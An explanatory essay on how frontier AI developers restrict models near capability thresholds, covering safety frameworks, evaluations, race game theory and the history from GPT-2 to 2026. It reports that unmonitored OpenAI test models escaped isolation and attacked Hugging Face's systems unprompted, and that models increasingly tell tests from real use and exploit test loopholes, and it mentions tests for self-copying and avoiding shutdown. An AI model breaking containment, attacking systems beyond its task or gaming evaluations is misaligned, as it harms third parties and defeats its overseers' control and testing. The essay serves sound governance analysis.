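# Restricting AI models before they cross a capability threshold

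## Capability thresholds and the ways to hold a model back

The companies that build the most capable AI models sometimes hold one back. They may delay its release, offer it only to vetted customers, keep it to themselves, or pause its training. At first they decided this case by case. Since 2023, many have published a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to the safeguards the developer will apply. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

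It is hard to decide when to restrict a model because developers learn what it can do mostly by testing it, and tests take time and miss things. If a company waits for proof that a model is dangerous, its own staff may already have been running it for weeks. Restricting the model sooner means losing time and revenue, perhaps unnecessarily.

### How developers build and release a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. Training adjusts these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training usually begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad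 knowledge but needs more work to be useful.

Much of that work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, people or software grade the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. This stage has its own risks because the model may need to run programs and use other tools while it learns, as in coding tasks.

Staff, and software agents working for them, next use the model inside the company, often for research towards its successor. The company may then release the model to the public. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

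Testing continues throughout, and the stages overlap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) pairs each stage with a main safeguard in its headings: isolated computing environments during research, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale after release.

### One threshold, and what tests can show about it

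OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a useful example because OpenAI has since applied it to a real model.

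In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Equipped with tools but without human help, it can find flaws of every severity that the software's makers do not yet know about, in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them.
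- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level, and must protect the model against theft while developing it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be adequate at that level, its rule is to "halt further development".

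The definition includes no test score, and OpenAI leaves it to judgement how many systems count as "many" and what counts as well defended. A group of its senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The wording may also change, since the company was redrafting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

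The test results come from capability evaluations, in which people try hard to bring out what a model can do in a dangerous domain. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores count as a warning. It can then commission slower work, such as attack exercises by experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outsiders. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software they have, to approximate what a determined attacker would get from it.

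Success in a well-run test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, such as breaking out of a well-defended browser. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because someone may later prompt it more skilfully or give it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could escape notice until after release. Tests can also overstate ability, because a model that does well on tidy exercises may do badly on messy real work.

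Scores can also rise quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in a closed environment. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. With jumps this large, a developer that waits for a dangerous score before acting will probably act too late. Developers can address this with a safety margin, which means acting on a test result set below the dangerous level of capability.

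### Three grounds for acting

A developer may act because evidence shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the developer cannot rule this out, or because it expects a future model to cross. Only the last two are pre-emptive, since the first follows the threshold rule.

OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical when it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. It concluded that the model was Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September.

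These two grounds differ in their burden of proof. A developer that waits until tests show a crossing treats the model as safe in the meantime, while one that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing treats the model as dangerous until it can. That may take a long time, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Poor tests therefore let the first developer carry on longer but require the second to act sooner.

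Precautionary activation means applying a threshold's safeguards to a model because its developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it was then using. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

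A forecast is based on trends, since the model may not exist yet. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. In its framework, OpenAI had already committed to begin work on safeguards once a system looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and to apply extra safeguards during development to any model it forecasts will become Critical.

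A forecast can prompt a company to start work on safeguards without delaying a model's release. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach the High threshold in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which did. The framework allowed the release provided the safeguards were good enough.

### The measures, from mildest to strongest

| Measure | What the developer does | Risks that remain |
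|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests; filters and monitors its use | Users who get around the protections; theft of the weights; internal use, unless the safeguards extend to it |
| Restricted access | Gives the model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to vetted users | Misuse by a vetted user or through a stolen account; theft; internal use |
| Delayed release | Holds a model back while safeguards improve | Theft and internal use during the delay; public misuse after it |
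| Withholding | Does not release a finished model to the public at all | Theft; internal use |
| Limits on internal use | Confines the model to isolated systems, or bars staff from using it for some purposes | Theft; accidents during training |
| Slowed or paused training | Postpones, shrinks or stops training runs | Everything that existing models can already do; rivals' models |

These measures are listed roughly from least to most burdensome for the developer, and a company can combine several. Fewer companies commit in writing to the more burdensome ones. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include safeguards on released models, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Those figures date from December 2025, before Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause.

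Theft appears in almost every row because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors. The developer's decisions about customers can't prevent this, so eleven of the twelve policies include security for the weights. A developer needs that security as soon as it has weights worth stealing.

Withholding a model from release does nothing to limit its use inside the company. In 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards, so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that they compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure and then systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. At least one of the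 models was unreleased, and OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Only the last two measures in the table bear directly on that kind of event. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while the company strengthened its research systems. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model, though no incident prompted the delay, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model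 pretraining to January* (2026). Developers call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. At present a company continues a run unless it finds a reason to stop, but under this proposal it would have to justify continuing. OpenAI presents the most rigorous form of this documentation as an aspiration.

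### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer measures the cyber ability of its model, Heron, with 100 attack-building tasks. The developer's experts guess that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve about 80 of them, so they set the alarm at 60, which leaves a safety margin of about 20 tasks.

In January, Heron does not exist yet. Its predecessor solves 40 tasks, and the trend suggests that Heron will solve between 65 and 85. The developer therefore *expects* Heron to cross the threshold. It has no model to restrict or withhold yet, but it can prepare by improving protection for the weights, setting up monitoring for the training runs, and working on filters. If the security will not be ready in time, the developer can delay pretraining.

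By May, pretraining is over and reinforcement learning is half done. A test version solves 68 tasks, which is above the alarm level but below the danger level. The testers cannot say whether they could get it to solve 80 with another month of effort. Because the developer *cannot rule out* a crossing, it now applies the full safeguards for the threshold, moves Heron to isolated machines, pauses the training runs that lack monitoring and postpones the release.

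In July, outside experts test Heron for two weeks, and it breaks into three well-defended systems unaided, which shows that it has crossed the threshold. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the developer may continue development only with safeguards adequate for that level of capability. It can then release Heron with its attack skills available only to vetted defenders, or withhold the model.

If the developer had waited until July to act, staff and agents would have used a model with these abilities under ordinary precautions from May onwards, and a thief could have copied it from ordinary servers. But if Heron had failed against every target in the experts' July tests, the precautions would have taken up two months and produced little except information. In May, the developer cannot tell which result it will get.

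### The main episodes

- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, for fear of misuse.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- May 2025: Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having confirmed that the model requires it.
- June and July 2025: OpenAI warns of High biological capability, then releases ChatGPT Agent with that rating.
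- December 2025: OpenAI begins planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity.
- February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause.
- April to July 2026: Anthropic restricts access to its model Claude Mythos, and a government order intervenes.
- August 2026: OpenAI slows work on Astra because it cannot rule out a Critical rating.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases Astra, its first Critical model, with the announcement in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
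- November 2026: Anthropic declares a threshold met on the strength of a forecast.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run.

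## What theory says about holding back while rivals race

The developer in the Heron example had no rivals, but real developers do. If a company spends two more months on tests, a competitor may release a similar model first. The public then faces the danger anyway, and the cautious company has lost customers. Researchers have modelled this problem since at least 2013. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these mathematical models, so they can't predict what a particular company will do, but they can show which conditions make restraint last and which of those a company could change.

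### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is set at random between zero and a maximum, µ. The team chooses only its safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, regardless of how careful the other teams were.

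A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. Skill matters more as µ grows. If µ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners. If µ is close to zero, cutting corners decides the race, and the teams end up taking no precautions.

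In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, but makes disaster more likely if it wins. With n teams, it expects to win only one race in n, so the added danger matters less to it as n grows, while the gain from a better chance of winning stays the same. These two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams, so more teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

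With enmity at its maximum and µ at 1.5, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 25% | 70% |
| Only their own skill | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's skill | 52% | 75% |

Knowledge of skill levels raises the danger because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can see that it will win only by cutting safety. When every team's skill is public, the leader cuts safety if its lead over the second-place team is small.

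There are exceptions in which more information or more teams reduce the risk. If enmity is 0.5 in the two-team race, the risk is 33% when teams know only their own skill and 30% when they know everyone's. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

These teams choose their safety level once. They can't stop halfway, test what they have built, or respond to a rival that slows down, all of which a safety framework is meant to allow.

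### Holding back as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why AI companies might be less careful than the companies would like to be. All three worked at OpenAI, and they count willingness to delay a release as part of responsible development. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, much of the harm may fall on other people, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

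Competition creates a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by hurrying. In February 2026, Anthropic appealed to this argument when it withdrew its commitment to pause. The problem is worst when being first is worth a lot, but being first may not be worth that much, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

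In a hypothetical game, two companies each have a finished model that may be dangerous, and each decides whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company releases | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is above 2/3. Both companies do best if both hold back, but a company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will still release.

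Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in this game:

- *High trust*: the company thinks its rival is more likely to hold back, so p is higher.
- *Shared upside*: joint restraint is worth more, say 5 instead of 4.
- *Low exposure*: holding back alone costs less, so that it yields 1 instead of 0.
- *Low advantage*: releasing alone yields less, say 2 instead of 3.
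- *Shared downside*: the outcome when both release is worse, say 1 instead of 2.

Any one of these payoff changes lowers the required probability from 2/3 to 1/2. Liability law and regulation can work this way by making it less profitable to release an unsafe model.

If the payoff of releasing alone rises from 3 to 5, releasing is worth 2 + 3p. This always exceeds the 4p from holding back, so a company does better by releasing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by releasing and 4 by holding back. It isn't obvious that AI companies are in this position. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they aren't and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

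Restraint is also harder to sustain before anyone has confirmed the danger. If both companies think their models are probably harmless, releasing now looks one point better than in the original payoffs, at 4 if the rival holds back and 3 if the rival releases. Holding back can then at best match releasing, and only if the rival is certain to hold back too. Precautionary activation means acting at this stage, when the evidence that would persuade a rival to join is still missing.

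Companies face such choices repeatedly, which helps. Suppose they play the version with the payoff of 5 every quarter. Over a year of joint restraint each gets 16. A company that releases in the first quarter, and whose rival follows in the second, gets 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. But if the rival takes three quarters to find out, the company gets 5 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 17, and cheating pays. (This assumes that the game goes on after the year ends. In a quarter that both companies know to be the last, releasing always pays.)

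A competitor clause in a company's policy lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. The clause limits what the company loses by holding back alone, and it gives rivals reason to expect that any lead will be short. But it depends on knowing what rivals have, and a company that overestimates a rival's model could drop its safeguards unnecessarily.

### Secrecy, detection and trust

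In several models from 2026, companies can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances independently at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do.

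The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, constant racing is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. In between, either racing or pacing can be stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one numerical example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had been willing to pace too, slowing down would have been the better choice.

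Firms can sustain pacing through a conditional promise, in which each keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does and races forever once the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm sees its rival's unreleased models only after a fixed delay. At intermediate risk, the promise holds only if this delay is short enough, since a firm that speeds up in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. The delay is especially relevant to withholding, because a company that withholds a model from the public also makes its progress harder for rivals to see.

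An earlier model by the same economists, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that only further development is dangerous, so existing AI models pose no risk. In this model, both firms stop by a definite point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped. Both may race until disaster if each learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, or if each thinks it too likely that its rival would never stop under any circumstances.

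In this model, more openness can make things worse. When trust is moderate and firms get news of each other somewhat faster, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped rather than stop first. This problem goes away when the news is very fast.

These results concern different information from *Racing to the Precipice*, which they seem to contradict. In that paper's 2013 model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are, and a close race tempts them to cut safety. In the 2026 models, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down, and they can reward it by slowing down too. A developer that publishes impressive test scores shows its rivals how skilled it is. To show them that it has slowed down, it would have to let someone check its training runs.

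### How much one company's restraint achieves

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work.) In the model, adding firms increases both speed and risk. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway. But if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

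*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less encouraging. It models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, while a commercial prize tends to go to whichever arrives first. In the main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

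If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, which means almost stopping its capability research, the other labs cut the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

The gap comes from what each lab counts when it considers another month of delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and would also lose ground in the contest for the prize. The lost ground accounts for most of the difference, but Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The starting risk of 75% is also an assumption.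 With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, so there is much less to gain.

The two models also differ on whether rivals slow down when one lab does. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. No evidence yet settles which case is closer to reality, so a company can't assume that its rivals will slow down if it does.

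Pausing may set a company back by less than the length of the pause. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab that pauses at the start makes up some of the lost time on the way to its goal, because its stock of computing power keeps growing while it waits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and argues that self-interest could lead to a moratorium. The country that loses the race still receives something if the race ends safely, and the smaller the winner's advantage, the less reason either country has to take risks to win.

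### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a hypothetical lab whose new AI model helps both attackers and defenders of software. Attackers need only find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. Defenders must find the flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. If both sides get the better model on the same day, attackers gain time to do damage before the fixes are in place. If the lab withholds the model completely, both sides keep the older one, so defenders gain nothing either.

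Restricted access does better than either. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the best policy in the model is to give defenders the new system 24 weeks before everyone else. That lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27.

The 24-week figure deserves little weight as a recommendation. Landolt and colleagues had a panel of five AI personas estimate how well each model performs each task, and they assumed a penalty for every week of delay. With one software flaw in the game instead of two, the best head start drops to 12 weeks. The game also has only one lab. If a competitor released an equally capable model in week five, attackers could use that model, and the rest of the delay would not protect anyone.

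### Commercial reasons to restrict a model

The sacrifice described so far is real. A company that holds back gives up revenue, may disappoint investors who paid for growth, and may lose customers who don't return. But restricting a model early can also serve the company's own interests, and an outsider who sees only the announcement can't easily tell what motivated it.

| Private reason to restrict early | Evidence that would point to it |
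|---|---|
| Reputation: the company avoids blame for an accident and looks responsible | Limits that attract publicity but barely affect dangerous uses |
| Recruitment: staff who worry about risk want to work there | Internal messages or staff surveys that link the decision to hiring and departures |
| Liability: fewer users means fewer lawsuits | Limits that follow legal advice or court rulings, and contracts that shift responsibility to customers |
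| Fear of regulation: voluntary limits may head off stricter laws | Announcements timed to pending bills, and limits that lapse once the bills fail |
| Copying: rivals can train cheaper models on a model's answers | Caps on the volume of answers and bans on competitors, even for harmless uses |
| Scarce computing power: the company can't serve everyone | Rationing of harmless and dangerous uses alike, which ends when new chips arrive |

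A company acting for safety should leave a different pattern. Its restrictions should cover only the dangerous abilities, if it can separate them from the rest. For example, if a model is alarmingly good at cyberattacks, ordinary users would lose access to that ability but could still use the model for translation. The restrictions should follow from test results or a rule the company wrote beforehand, and they should end when safeguards improve or tests no longer find the danger.

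Whether a company also restricts internal use is especially revealing about its motives. A company that fears theft or a loss of control has reason to limit use by its own staff as well as its customers, but one with only commercial motives does not. In Gan's model, customers and researchers share the same chips, so a company that stops serving an AI model to the public can use the spare capacity to build the next one sooner, which could speed up the race.

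A company's public calls for regulation are weak evidence of its motives. In the University of Chicago article, Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may support rules for the whole industry because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up. Lifting restrictions as soon as a rival releases a similar model isn't conclusive evidence either, because the company may want its customers back or may reasonably judge that the restrictions no longer protect anyone.

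Motives also overlap. A company may have both a dangerous model and too few chips, which is one reason observers disagree about why Anthropic withheld Mythos in 2026. The best evidence comes from cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions. If new chips arrive and the company still keeps the model from paying customers until its safeguards pass a test, a chip shortage no longer explains the decision.

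## From case-by-case caution to written thresholds, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known decision to hold back a language model, more than four years before any company had a safety framework. It had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of plausible text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would publish a paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

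OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. The model was weak by later standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time. OpenAI had no test result showing that the model was dangerous, and it had not defined how capable a model would have to be to count as dangerous. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

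OpenAI also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before publishing the next. Meanwhile it shared the two largest versions privately with research partners. The table gives each version's size in parameters, or weights, and its score in a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found its text.

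| Public release (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | No score published |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI first gave the sizes of the two smallest versions as 117 and 345 million.)

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. None had published a full-size version. Hugging Face had also chosen a staged release, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They did so voluntarily, which is some evidence that other developers may follow one that holds back. Today's companies might behave differently, since far less money was at stake in 2019. Even then, not every developer slowed down. The chipmaker NVIDIA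 had already trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest.

In the partners' research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but its own reached about 95%. If one article in a hundred were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time would wrongly flag about five human-written articles for every machine-written one it caught.

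OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it says that the model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the version already available, and that publishing it would help people working on detection. It adds that other groups had released larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 now did little to limit access to such models. OpenAI says it kept to its original schedule despite those releases, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

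OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had found nobody doing it. This finding doesn't establish whether the caution was necessary, because the public had only the smaller versions during that period and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The absence of misuse could mean that the delay worked, or that the full model would have been harmless from the start.

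Staged publication of weights did not become the usual practice for the most capable models. A developer cannot take back weights it has published, but it can tighten access to a model kept on its own servers if something goes wrong. Private sharing with partners lasted longer, and both Anthropic and OpenAI included access for vetted users in their 2023 frameworks.

### Holding back to avoid a race

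Anthropic's first decision to withhold a model had a different purpose. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mentions this decision while discussing how the company tried not to speed up AI progress. Anthropic began offering Claude to users once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

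In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once a competitor had released its own model, that reason for waiting no longer applied. Amodei estimated that the world "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

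His account fits what Anthropic wrote in 2023, but he is an interested party looking back, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the decision could have delayed the public race by at most about eight months. How much Anthropic gave up by waiting is also uncertain, because an early chatbot from a small company might not have attracted as many users as ChatGPT.

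Anthropic withheld the model because it worried about what rivals would do after seeing it, and did not claim that the model itself could cause severe harm. A capability threshold would not have covered that concern, since a model can be harmless in use and still set off a race between developers.

OpenAI considered the same problem before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discusses "acceleration", the risk that a launch would intensify racing, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how the launch's timing, publicity and method of selling access would affect acceleration. They expected that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity would each reduce it.

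OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the additional six months. It published no estimate of how large the reduction would have been, so readers can't tell from the forecast whether the delay would have been worthwhile. OpenAI described its forecasting approach as experimental.

OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, examine early versions of GPT-4. The center tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at this. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version and training the model for the tasks, and the testers could do neither. OpenAI released the model before those tests had taken place. The company then had capability evaluations, but no published rule about what should happen if they were incomplete or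 if a model did badly.

### Anthropic's first policy

The Alignment Research Center had proposed such rules, and Anthropic became the first major developer to adopt them. Anthropic described its rules as having an "if-then structure". If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train stronger ones until particular safeguards are in place.

Anthropic (2023) set out the details in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September. It borrowed the idea of AI Safety Levels from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The company placed its current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would require ASL-3 if it met either of two conditions:

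- It substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks.
- It showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

A model counted as having these abilities even if someone would need to spend up to 1% of its training cost to bring them out. This mattered because a thief could retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals for less than that.

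Anthropic separated the danger of possessing a model from the danger of using it. The company required security against theft before it trained an ASL-3 model, and protections against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. Even if it kept the model from the public, it would log internal use and monitor it for harmful activity.

The policy included a commitment to pause training whenever the company's ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe. If a test raised an alarm and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would activate it and continue. If the security was not ready, training would stop while staff investigated. What followed depended on what they found:

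- *The alarm was overcautious.* Anthropic would design better tests and amend the policy before it resumed training.
- *The model was close to the next level.* Training would remain paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place.
- *The model had already passed the next level.* Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.
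- *A released model was more capable than its tests had shown.* Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses had become an emergency.

These rules were meant to trigger early, so they required action before a model became dangerous. Forecasts did not trigger such requirements, and although Anthropic promised to predict each model's capabilities before training it, the predictions were only meant to inform its executives and board.

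The company also said that it would plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that its models could not be dangerous just because other companies' models were, an excuse that developers later wrote into competitor clauses. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

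### OpenAI's scores and Google DeepMind's early warnings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act autonomously. In each area, OpenAI would rate a model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, once without safeguards and once with them. The company could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower.

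A model could therefore be highly dangerous without safeguards and still reach the public. If it scored High for biological weapons, OpenAI could release it once filters and refusals had lowered the score to Medium. Limiting access to trusted users could also count as a safeguard. Even if a model scored Critical, OpenAI could continue research that made it safer.

Forecasts mattered more in OpenAI's framework than in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI promised to act if a model reached a risk level or was forecast to reach it, with safeguards due by the time it did. An example in the framework indicated that OpenAI might halt a training run because of a forecast alone. In the example, staff discover a better prompting technique, and their new projections show that a model will be Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has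 safeguards that will keep the risk at High or below.

Its leaders would decide whether it did so, and they could decide without consulting the Safety Advisory Group, though the board could overrule them. The framework described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, defined "Critical Capability Levels", the company's term for capability thresholds, in autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. One was the ability to speed up a leading lab's algorithmic progress threefold. The company would use early-warning tests to detect a model approaching a level, then write a response plan.

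Google DeepMind left itself more choice than Anthropic did about how to respond if a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready. It would pause development or release, or take additional steps such as designing more precise tests. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the response should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks. They expected the framework to be fully in place by early 2025.

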